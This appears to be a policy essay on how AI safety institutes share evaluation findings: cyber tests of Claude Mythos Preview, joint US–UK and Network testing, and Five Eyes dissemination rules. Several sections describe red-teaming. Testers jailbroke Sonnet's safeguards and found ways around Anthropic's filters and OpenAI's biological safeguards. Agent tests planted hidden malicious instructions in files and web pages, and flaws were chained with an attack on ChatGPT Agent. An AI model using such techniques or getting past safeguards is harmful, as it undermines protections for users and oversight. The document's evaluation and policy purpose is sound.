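An invented example shows how this could cancel out the benefit. A rival runs 10 risky AI projects a year, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident, so the chance of at least one accident is about 10%. American advice halves the risk of each project. If the rival changes nothing else, the yearly chance falls to about 5%. If it responds by doubling the number of projects to 20, the chance goes back to almost 10%.

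Supporters of sharing can reply that the rival would have to double its projects before the benefit disappeared, and that other limits, such as access to advanced chips, may prevent this. Bessent thinks China's own chip industry is probably many years behind. A developer in a close race may also be taking large risks already, in which case safety advice would not speed it up much.

But a developer that ignores danger may also ignore safety advice. Sharing safety work does the most good when a rival worries about accidents but doesn't know how to prevent them, and that rival is also the most likely to speed up development once it does know.

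The effect therefore depends on the kind of help. A method that makes AI agents follow long instructions reliably could prevent accidents, but it would also make them more useful to an army. Evidence of an unsolved problem is more likely to slow a rival down. If American testers show that a popular safety test fails to catch deception, a Chinese developer that relied on the test has a reason to delay its next model and has learned nothing that would make the model more powerful.

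## Whether safety results can be separated from capabilities

The four positions rest on different assumptions about how often an institute can share the useful part of a result while withholding the dangerous part. Within a single evaluation, this may be possible for some results but not others.

### The parts of one cyber evaluation

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but at first gave it only to selected organisations, so the public had no access when UK AISI tested it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes tests that included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and find a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

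The harder test was an attack on a simulated company network. It took 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and UK AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the result doesn't show that the model could beat a well-defended target.

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview to look for unknown flaws in real software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) withholds most of the details because more than 99% of the flaws still had no patch.

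An institute that ran all of these tests, and also tried to get past the model's safeguards, would have to decide how to handle seven kinds of material. The table ranks them from least to most dangerous, based on the damage a full leak could do in its first week. The ranking is a judgement, and it would change for a model that attackers could already download.

| Part | What a defender gains | What an attacker or competing developer gains | How long it stays sensitive |
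|---|---|---|---|
| Headline score | A sense of how urgent repairs are | Knowledge of which model is worth stealing | Weeks or months |
| Task set | The ability to repeat the test on other models | Training material, and a way to inflate scores | As long as institutes use the tasks |
| Software and prompting that draw out full ability | More accurate tests, and better tools for finding its own flaws | More skill from a model it already has | Until similar tools are common |
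| Fixes | Protection, once installed | A pointer to the flaw | Until most users have updated |
| Safeguard weaknesses | A chance to repair them or add monitoring | A way to misuse the model | Until the developer repairs them; indefinitely for open-weight models |
| Software flaws | A chance to repair them | A way into systems that run the software | Until most users have installed a patch |
| Transcripts | A check on the score and the reasons for failures | Possibly all of the above, plus examples to train on | As long as the most sensitive thing in them |

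Less dangerous material sometimes needs protection for longer. An unpatched flaw in a web browser may be extremely dangerous for a few weeks and nearly harmless a year later. Leaking a task set does little immediate damage, but an institute may want to keep the set private for years.

### The hard cases

Headline scores go out of date quickly. When UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, the model finished the same simulated attack in 6 of 10 attempts. An ally that doesn't know the test conditions can also misread a score and underestimate the danger. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after testers raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The institute warns that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million.

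The set-up used to draw out a model's abilities includes both harmless and sensitive information. UK AISI wants evaluators to report their limits on tokens, time and cost, which would help an attacker very little. The software and prompts are riskier to share because attackers can use them, but defenders want them for finding flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a compromise in which the company gives such tools to qualifying customers' security teams on request.

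Transcripts, the full records of what a model did during a test, are especially useful for checking a result. Mythos Preview at first failed to complete a second simulated attack, which targeted industrial control systems. UK AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show that the model was bad at industrial attacks, because it had got stuck in the ordinary IT sections. Someone who saw only the failure might have concluded that the model posed little risk to industrial sites such as power stations. The newer version completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

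Developers can also train a weaker model to imitate a stronger model's successful transcripts. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) used 486 such transcripts to train open-weight models in three sizes. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), training on synthetic transcripts raised a 14-billion-parameter model's success rate on one set of hacking challenges from 2.0% to 7.7%. The models trained in *CyberForge* (2026) mostly moved towards the stronger model's working habits, such as checking their edits.

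These studies don't show how much a leading developer would gain, because they used much weaker models. The synthetic transcripts in *Cyber-Zero* also weaken the case for secrecy, since a developer that can generate its own training material has less need to steal it. Real transcripts are still valuable if the unreleased model can do things that no available model can. Editing them offers limited protection. An institute can delete the names of flaws, but an ally needs to check the model's sequence of decisions, which a competitor would also train on.

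AI has made it much faster to work back from a patch to the flaw it repairs. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview built eight working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from 18 security patches for the Firefox browser. The first took just under an hour, whereas Mozilla had released the repaired browser 18 days after the patch became public. The model built another eight from 21 Windows patches, at an average cost of about $2,000. An institute could help allied hospitals and power companies prepare to update on the day a patch appears. It can't solve the problem by keeping the fix secret, because a fix protects nobody until people install it.

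Safeguard weaknesses are easy to describe in general terms, but their details are harder to manage than those of software flaws. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that machine-learning models are shaped by data instead of a programmer's logic, so their weaknesses are often harder to pinpoint but can be easy to exploit. A developer may block one version of an attack while a similar one still works.

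UK AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have supported schemes that reward outsiders for reporting ways to bypass AI safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* proposes an independent clearinghouse to assess reports and pass them to everyone affected. That would help when one weakness affects several companies' models, but the clearinghouse would be an attractive target because it would hold a large collection of working attacks.

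### Whether disclosure helps attackers or defenders more

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a general framework for these cases. The effect on attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, which the paper calls counterfactual possession, and whether they can use it. The benefit to defenders depends on these same two factors, and also on how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

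Publication matters most to people in the middle range of capability, which Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". It makes little difference to an intelligence service that could make the discovery itself, or to an amateur who can't understand the paper. Who falls in the zone depends on what is published. A finished tool helps people with little skill, while a scientific insight helps experts who had nearly reached it themselves.

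They also reject the excuse that somebody else would soon have published the same thing, and say researchers should ask which policy they would want the whole field to follow. This is a good reason for institutes to agree on common rules, since one institute gains little by withholding a method that its allies publish.

The framework explains why security researchers usually publish software flaws after a delay. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs install it automatically. Biologists can't count on a similar fix, because some viruses have no effective vaccine. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to be harder to defend against than software flaws because it often exploits ordinary human habits. Criminals had already used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, and no software update can remove people's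 tendency to trust a familiar voice. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases.

Under this framework, two results from the same cyber evaluation can call for different handling. Suppose a test finds an unknown flaw in a web browser. Attackers might well find it themselves, since some open-source models already find bugs about as well as Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). The browser's developer can fix the flaw and update users' browsers automatically. The institute should tell the developer immediately, and can tell everyone else once most users have updated.

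The same test might produce software and prompts that double a model's success rate at breaking into networks. A large intelligence service probably has similar tools already, but a criminal group with moderate skills and an open-weight model may not, and it could start using these the day they were published. No patch exists, because the tools work by making the model better at its task. Defenders could use them to search their own systems for flaws, but they would have to fix every important one they found, while an attacker needs only one that somebody missed. Under the framework, it is therefore better to give the tools to other institutes and vetted security teams first, and to publish them when similar ones are common.

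The browser example is also less typical of software than it was in 2020. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of patches for only 629, or about 12%. Some reports were recent and others may have been mistaken, so the eventual repair rate for real flaws should be higher. But Anthropic said in May that some maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The software industry usually publishes a flaw after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if that comes sooner. If maintainers can't keep up, some flaws will still be dangerous when the 90 days run out.

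Anthropic publishes a hash of each report to record that a finding exists without revealing it. A hash is a short code calculated from the text, and nobody can practically turn it back into the original. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that the text matches. An institute could do the same with test results to show later that it had not altered them. But a hash can't serve as a warning, because until the results are published, readers can't tell whether it represents a serious flaw or a worthless finding.

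Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave out the other benefits of openness, such as holding laboratories to account. An institute could therefore have good reason to publish a result even if it decides that the result helps attackers slightly more than defenders.

### When safety research makes models more capable

Safety research can also help a competing developer build a better model, even if no attacker gains anything. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose which of two answers from a model they prefer. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers the second one scores highly. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced an influential version in 2017, partly because they wanted AI systems to pursue goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

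RLHF helped developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and it also made the models much better products. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year. Other developers could hardly have learned to train refusals from a redacted account of RLHF without also learning to make models more useful, because the same training steps do both. It is hard to say how much this safety research sped developers up, because they might have found another way to make useful chatbots.

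In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues measured how closely safety benchmarks track general ability. They combined 12 standard ability tests into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation in scores among 26 chat models. They then compared how the models ranked on this score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings match exactly, and −100% means one is the reverse of the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

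| What the benchmark rewards | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday ethical considerations | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Holding a conversation in the way people prefer | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | −86.0% |

About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Ren and colleagues warned that companies could therefore present an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. The correlations show that stronger models did better on a benchmark, but they don't directly measure spillover, because a safety method that raises the same score may or may not make a model stronger. The cyberattack figure is the most relevant to the institutes, because it suggests that a test of hacking knowledge is largely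 a test of general capability. The results of such a test are useful for safety because of how defenders use them.

Those models are now old, and later tests have had more mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour in areas such as cybersecurity, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 (10% on the scale above) between general ability and safety. Its measure of ability came from LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Ren and colleagues had examined the same site's rankings as an alignment benchmark, which suggests that the line between capability and safety measures is blurred.

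The scoring rule and the number of models tested can also affect how closely safety results track capabilities. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One of their benchmarks asks a model to judge whether records of AI agents' behaviour are safe. When they gave equal weight to safe and unsafe records, the results had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. When they counted only how often a model recognised safe records, the correlation was 0.16, though it had been 0.85 with their first nine models. An apparent trade-off between two safety benchmarks also disappeared when they increased the number of models from seven to 18.

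*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks and found that capability tests labelled with the same concept tended to rank models similarly, but safety tests with a shared label did not. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that, for small models, the overlap between safety tests and capability depended heavily on how each test was built. Quoting one figure for the overlap between safety and capability therefore makes little sense, and neither does setting one sharing rule for everything called safety research.

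The overlap can also change from one model to the next. In March 2026 Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. The model produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts on a set of Firefox flaws. A month later Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview produced 181 on the same test, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to write exploits. They attributed this to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing software. A method for improving a model's ability to repair software might therefore have looked safe to share in March but much less safe a month later.

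### Which results separate, and how to test the rest

Institutes can usually publish headline scores, testing limits and general statements about safeguards, because these can be separated from capabilities. The exception is a score that would reveal to thieves an ability they didn't know an unreleased model had. Software flaws and their fixes become safe to publish once someone has written a patch and people have installed it. Weaknesses in a closed model's safeguards can also become safe to publish after they are fixed, but those in open-weight models can't. Sharing within a restricted group is therefore needed only temporarily for software flaws and closed-model weaknesses.

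Safety information is hard to separate from capabilities information in transcripts and in tools for drawing out a model's abilities, because defenders and attackers want the same parts. Task sets can be partly separated, since an institute can publish a few harmless examples, but its partners need the real tasks to compare results. Safety training methods vary too much for a general rule.

An experiment could show how much the disputed material helps attackers and defenders. UK AISI could recruit teams with different levels of skill and give each the same open-weight model inside a sealed network. Some teams would try to secure a test system and others would try to break into it. Each team would receive either the score and testing limits alone, an edited transcript with a general description of the tools, or the complete material. If the edited version gave defenders most of the benefit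 of the complete material and helped attackers very little, institutes could share it widely. If it helped moderately skilled attackers as much as defenders, only a small group should receive it. UK AISI would have to repeat the experiment as models improved.

Comparing finished models doesn't show whether safety training affected their capabilities. To test this, researchers could train one copy of a model with a safety method and another without it, using the same amount of computing power, then compare what the two can do. They would choose the tests and scoring rules in advance and repeat the experiment with models from several developers.

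Matched copies would also reduce the number of models needed. With about 19 models, Wang and colleagues could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or stronger. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 would take more than 80 models by the usual formula. Outside researchers could run the matched comparison on open-weight models now, but only the developers could train copies of the strongest closed models, and they may not want to reveal that a safety method also gives them a commercial advantage.

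## What joint testing by the institutes has produced

The institutes have tested models together since 2024, in pairs or in groups of up to nine. These tests give some evidence on whether sharing produces safety results that one institute would have missed. Most of the scores are outdated because current models are much stronger, but it still matters how the institutes divided the work and what they learned by comparing results.

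### Two tests before release in 2024

The US and British institutes first tested an unreleased model together in autumn 2024. It was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking, and software and AI development, as well as its safeguards. They then tested OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December, in the same areas except safeguards.

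Each institute chose and ran its own tasks, and the two discussed methods and how to interpret the findings. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) called the Sonnet exercise parallel testing, which is probably a better description than "joint". UK AISI did not publish its biology results for either model, so the public saw only the American ones.

The hacking results show what a second institute can add. In both countries' tests, a model got credit for a challenge if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

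| Hacking test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: challenges suited to someone with one to three years' experience | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |

For both models, the two institutes' comparisons pointed in opposite directions. The Sonnet differences mean very little, since each amounts to about one challenge and the institutes did not always use the same comparison models. In the American test, o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that none of them solved. The British test found no clear jump in hacking ability, though anyone who saw only the American result might have reported one. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* concluded that o1 was largely on a par with the other models except in cryptography.

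That is a modest gain from having two institutes, and the scores were not very stable. The upgraded Sonnet scored 36% on the British challenges in November and 46% in December. In their technical report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) give o1's score on those challenges as 46% in one place and 36% in another.

The institutes also acknowledged that they had the models for only a short time and that the version of o1 they received had trouble using tools. In the earlier report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is safe to release.

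Both institutes also got past Sonnet's safeguards, the Americans with public jailbreaks and the British with both public and private ones. Their agreement is useful because they used partly different attacks. But NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, so the tests mostly confirmed a known problem. The Center for AI Policy was more alarmed, arguing in *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails* that the results exposed significant shortcomings and showed why the institutes' work was important.

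### Work on safeguards in 2025 and tests in 2026

In 2025 the institutes moved towards longer projects, in which they tested safeguards repeatedly as the developers changed them.

CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses websites and software on a person's behalf. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), a skilled attacker could sometimes have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI's staff at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker, but they then found that combining the flaws with an attack on the agent itself worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

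UK AISI concentrated on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. From May 2025 its staff tested prototypes and retested them after OpenAI strengthened them. They filed more than a dozen detailed reports, which led OpenAI to repair its software, enforce its policies better and retrain some of its filters. Towards the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who tried.

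Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of the filters that protect its models. The testers found several ways around them, before and after release, according to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The company patched some of the weaknesses. In one case it redesigned the system, because blocking a single attack would not have stopped similar ones.

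This is good evidence that government testers can make models safer, since they found faults the developers had missed and the developers fixed them. It is much weaker evidence for sharing between governments. OpenAI describes the American and British work mostly as separate projects, and Anthropic credits "government red-teamers" without saying which institute found what. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes CAISI's work as a partnership with UK AISI but gives no example of one institute building on what the other found. CAISI had planned closer cooperation when it signed its first agreements with the two companies in 2024, intending to work closely with the British institute on the feedback it gave them.

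CAISI later made similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. More agreements could lead to more joint tests, but the o1 report appears to be the last joint report the two institutes published on an unreleased model. They also tested Kimi K3 together in 2026, but that model is open-weight, so neither institute depended on the other for access.

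### Why three institutes got different scores from one model

The clearest case of institutes correcting one another comes from a test that contained nothing sensitive. In a pilot for the Network in October and November 2024, the US, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, to see whether they would get the same results. They used public sets of school maths problems and reading questions, and the US institute also ran a test in 14 languages. According to Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), the institutes knew that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

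For the maths problems, all three teams gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same eight examples, but their scores still differed by more than five percentage points. Singapore's score was 89.9%.

The trouble came from how the teams collected and marked the answers. A model usually responds to a maths problem with several lines of working and then a final number. The testers limit the length of the response, and a separate program extracts the final number and compares it with the correct one. If the response reaches the length limit before the last line, the program may find no answer or pick up a number from an earlier step. It may also fail to recognise a correct answer in an unexpected format, such as "18 apples in total" instead of "18". In these cases, the model loses a mark for a problem it could solve.

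The three teams exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to their length limits and how their programs extracted answers. After they corrected the code, Singapore's score rose from about 90% to 96.2%, compared with 96.4% for the United States and 94.8% for Britain. The corrections removed roughly six in ten of the model's apparent errors in Singapore's first run.

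If Singapore's team had worked alone, it would have had little reason to doubt its first score of 89.9%, which looks plausible. The same mistake in a test of a dangerous ability could lead an institute to conclude that a model lacks the ability when the test had merely cut it off. Exchanging scores would have revealed the gap, but the teams needed the code and transcripts to find its cause. Code and transcripts from hacking or weapons tests are among the hardest things to share safely.

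Some differences in the results come from deliberate choices of method. On the reading questions, the American team scored 82.7, the Singaporean team 77.5 and the British team 73.3. The Americans had spent longer improving their instructions and had asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two teams used basic instructions. The American score is probably closer to what a determined user could get, and the other two may be closer to ordinary use. All three are legitimate measurements, but if two institutes had used these different methods on different models, a reader could easily have mistaken the gap for a difference between the models.

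### Safety tests in ten languages

Nine of the Network's ten members, all but the United States, took part in its second exercise in early 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua et al., 2026) describes how Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, including English, French, Telugu and Kiswahili. The members prepared more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as violent crime, privacy and jailbreaking, and human graders judged whether each answer was acceptable.

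On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85% of the time and the other 74%. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, and both models did worst at resisting jailbreaks. Vij and colleagues name the two models but don't say which model got which score, so the results are of limited use to anyone choosing between them.

The exercise was more informative about grading. Because reading thousands of answers takes a long time, testers often have another AI model grade them. The grading model disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15% of the Telugu ones. The most common disagreement occurred when the tested model gave a warning followed by the harmful information, and the grading model accepted the answer. An institute without Japanese or Telugu speakers could have run the same test and reported the grading model's results without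 noticing its mistakes.

The Canadian graders found a different kind of problem in the Cantonese test. One question treated the use of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* as a possible copyright violation, but the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since the start of 2016, so helping with the request would not have violated copyright there.

The exercise shows that members can fill gaps in one another's expertise. It can't show how often two institutes would have disagreed about the same answer, because members mostly graded answers in different languages.

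### Agents, fraud and hacking

The same nine members ran a third exercise, on AI agents, and published the results in July 2025. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* calls this exercise the Network's largest. The United States again did not take part, although the hacking tests used software that CAISI had published.

Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Some tasks were explicit requests to do something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. A third group were ordinary requests that an agent could handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them contained a password. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other.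 These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing an innocent task or being unable to complete it.

The Canadian team noticed that pass rates alone could be misleading. One model appeared to protect sensitive information better in Farsi than in English. But the models were worse at using their tools in Farsi, so they often started a harmful task and failed to finish it. The team expected them to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable.

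UK AISI led the hacking tests and ran them with the EU's AI Office and Australia, while Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results. The three testing teams gave two open-weight models 119 hacking challenges and changed one setting at a time, such as the randomness of the models' output, the instructions, or the tools available. Most changes made little difference to the success rate.

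The analysts also searched the transcripts of one set of failed attempts for signs of a faulty test environment, and found them in 13% of one model's failures and 40% of the other's. In one challenge, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was actually called "encrypt.py", which caused 4 out of 10 attempts to fail. More capable models would probably have got around many of these problems, but the published success rates may still be too low.

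Joint work did not prevent mistakes in the write-up. In their statistical analysis, Seah and colleagues found that greater randomness hurt Model E but did not affect Model F. Their list of key findings reverses the two models, as does UK AISI's summary. Readers could spot the error because the members had published the analysis as well as the conclusions.

Lessons about method can also go out of date. In this exercise, doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, though Seah and colleagues warned that stronger models might behave differently. In UK AISI's later hacking tests, even 10 million tokens were too few for some tasks.

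### What the first best-practice document settles

Members had agreed on some general principles by February 2026. They thought evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it, and choose whether to measure a model's best performance or its performance in ordinary use. They also wanted evaluators to check transcripts for errors, estimate the uncertainty in their results and explain the main findings in language policymakers can follow.

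The Network completed its first best-practice document around the time of the Seoul meeting in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute, it is mainly for third-party evaluators, meaning outside organisations that test other people's models, and it complements guidance NIST had already published. It covers how to set a test's objectives, choose suitable benchmarks, record the settings and scoring rules, and find bugs. The three teams in the 2024 pilot might have noticed that their length limits differed if they had compared such records before they started.

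Members still disagree about several other matters. The AI Security Institute lists five open questions from their discussions with industry. One is whether an evaluation should begin with a risk model, an account of how the ability being measured could lead to real harm. Another is how flexible a standard report template should be. The other three are what to test first when resources are short, how to test a complete product as well as the model inside it, and how much to disclose.

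Three members published their own answers to the last three questions in Seoul. France's institute suggests asking which decision a test could change, and running cheap tests first to see whether expensive ones are worthwhile. Singapore's institute discusses how to build realistic tests for whole systems. Canada's answer is the proposal for selective disclosure, which is the most relevant of the three to sharing among allies.

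### What joint work has added

| Joint work | Unreleased model? | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| US–UK tests of Sonnet and o1, 2024 | Yes | Detailed reports, without the British biology results |
| Network pilot, 2024 | No | Scores and the reasons they differed |
| Network language exercise, 2025 | No | Methods and results, with the scores anonymised |
| Network agent exercise, 2025 | Apparently not | Methods and results, with the models anonymised |
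| Safeguards work with OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | In part | General accounts by the two companies |
| US–UK test of Kimi K3, 2026 | No, an open-weight model | CAISI's results |

The Network itself has published most of what is known about its exercises, which are a good argument for cooperating on methods. The pilot corrected a wrong score, and native speakers caught mistakes that a grading model had missed. Seah and colleagues reasonably cite the agent exercise to show what international scientific collaboration can do. But the institutes did all this with public tests and models that were already available, so they could have done much the same without a restricted circle.

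Sharing results within a restricted circle is supposed to help most with unreleased models, but the public evidence for this is little more than the o1 comparison, in which the British test tempered the American one. The AI Security Institute believes its work with CAISI and the companies "underscores the value of UK-US partnership on AI security". It may be right, since the two institutes could have exchanged important warnings that neither can publish. The unpublished British biology results are an obvious candidate.

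The most impressive results come from accounts by OpenAI and Anthropic, which chose what to include and have an interest in showing that voluntary testing works. OpenAI also put its biological safeguards through more than 5,000 hours of other testing, so other testers might have found some of the same flaws. Writing about the American agreements in 2024, Schwartz worried in *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government improve AI* that OpenAI's lobbying could undermine the US institute's purpose. The quick repairs of 2025 suggest that government testing wasn't only for appearances, but they don't show how the institutes would respond if a company refused to fix something.

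CAISI and UK AISI could give outsiders better evidence without revealing anything dangerous. Suppose they test the same model separately, and CAISI finds 10 serious flaws while UK AISI finds 12, including 6 that CAISI also found. Together they have found 16 flaws, including 6 that CAISI missed and 4 that UK AISI missed.

The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many flaws both teams missed. UK AISI found 6 of CAISI's 10 flaws, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the flaws in the model, its 12 would imply a total of about 20, leaving about 4 that neither team found. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations the same way. The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to find the same easy flaws, which is quite likely when they share methods. The institutes would have to show each other their full lists to make this estimate, but they would only need to publish the three counts.

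## How Five Eyes intelligence sharing works and what carries over

If two institutes shared full lists of unrepaired flaws with each other, they would need rules about who else could read them. The Five Eyes countries have had such rules since the 1940s, and Britain and Canada already plan to send sensitive AI reports through Five Eyes channels. But the rules were written for intercepted messages, and some of them fit AI testing badly.

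### The UKUSA agreement

Britain and the United States signed the founding agreement, now known as UKUSA, on 5 March 1946 to continue their wartime work on signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. The American and British signals intelligence agencies, the NSA and GCHQ, released the text and many related papers in June 2010.

A 1956 revision, filed with NSA's *Amendment No. 4 to the Appendices to the UKUSA Agreement* (1955), was meant to change as little as possible. Under its terms, the partners exchange everything from raw intercepts to translated messages. The exchange is "unrestricted" unless one partner asks to exclude something and the other agrees. Under an appendix, each side supplies its material continuously, without waiting for a request.

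The rule for methods, such as codebreaking techniques, is looser. Either partner may withhold a method without the other's consent when its "special interests" require it, but it must notify the other partner and describe the method well enough to convey why it matters. The withholding partner also judges whether its description is good enough, so the rule depends partly on good faith. The published summary of the 2024 US–UK memorandum on AI contains no similar rule. Without notice that a finding is being withheld, an institute may not know to ask for it.

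An appendix to the UKUSA agreement calls it "undesirable and impracticable" as a main principle to give either country sole responsibility for a major task. The agencies would cut duplication by agreement, but both would normally still receive all the raw intercepts, so each could check the other's conclusions.

Neither partner could deal with a third party on communications intelligence without the other's agreement, or even reveal that UKUSA existed. Commonwealth countries were neither parties to the agreement nor third parties. The United States needed British approval before making arrangements with any of them except Canada, where it only had to hear British views first.

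The NSA dates Canada's entry to 1948 and Australia's and New Zealand's to 1956, though the papers suggest a more gradual process. By the mid-1950s all three had formally promised to follow the main rules of UKUSA, which Britain and the United States had written, and had accepted its security regulations in full. Australia's signals agency in Melbourne was still a joint organisation with British and New Zealand staff, and GCHQ controlled its technical work. Britain and the United States also agreed not to pass each other's reports to the three newcomers without consent, so the newcomers received less intelligence at first.

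### One report, from its author to a partner agency

Suppose an NSA analyst reads intercepted messages in which criminals discuss a way to make a popular AI model attack hospital databases. The analyst writes a report and classifies it by the harm a leak could do. A security clearance makes someone eligible to read reports at that level, but they must also need the report for their work, a rule called need-to-know. NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946) limited such reports to people who needed them for their duties and had been "indoctrinated", meaning briefed on the source. Both governments kept lists of these people and tried to keep the lists short.

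The analyst then considers marking the report ORCON (originator control), which would bar anyone from passing it beyond its approved readers without the NSA's permission. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, sets out the American rules in *Application of Dissemination Controls*. An agency may use the marking only if the classification and other controls are not enough. Accepted grounds include protecting a source that the target could shut down and limiting who sees an assessment of cyber weaknesses, both of which could apply here.

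Another marking tells readers which foreign governments may have the report. A companion document, ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls* on foreign release, describes four:

| Marking | What it means |
|---|---|
| NOFORN | No foreign government may have the information in any form unless the originator consents |
| REL TO | The countries named may receive a copy |
| RELIDO | A designated disclosure official may decide, without asking the originator |
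| DISPLAY ONLY | The countries named may see the information but not keep a copy |

The NSA wants GCHQ to have this report, so an authorised official applies the tests in ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence*. The United States must expect an identifiable benefit, and Britain must be likely to protect the report and unlikely to use it in a way that harms American interests. The official approves release to Britain. The analyst also writes a second version below a "tearline", a dividing mark on the page. This version leaves out the source and contains only advice for hospitals to update certain software.

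When the report reaches GCHQ, a 1961 security agreement applies. Privacy International obtained the terms through a lawsuit and quotes them in *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018). Britain must protect the report about as well as the United States does, keep it from other governments unless Washington approves, and use it only for the purpose given. Britain must also respect private rights such as trade secrets.

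If GCHQ's staff now want to show the full report to UK AISI, Canada or the model's developer, the ORCON marking means they have to ask the NSA. When an American agency asks, the originator has three days to review the request and normally no more than seven to decide, or 24 hours if the matter is urgent. The originator must explain a refusal in writing, and the agency can appeal to the director of national intelligence. These rules don't guarantee a British agency the same treatment, but it can pass on the tearline version if the NSA has cleared that for wider use.

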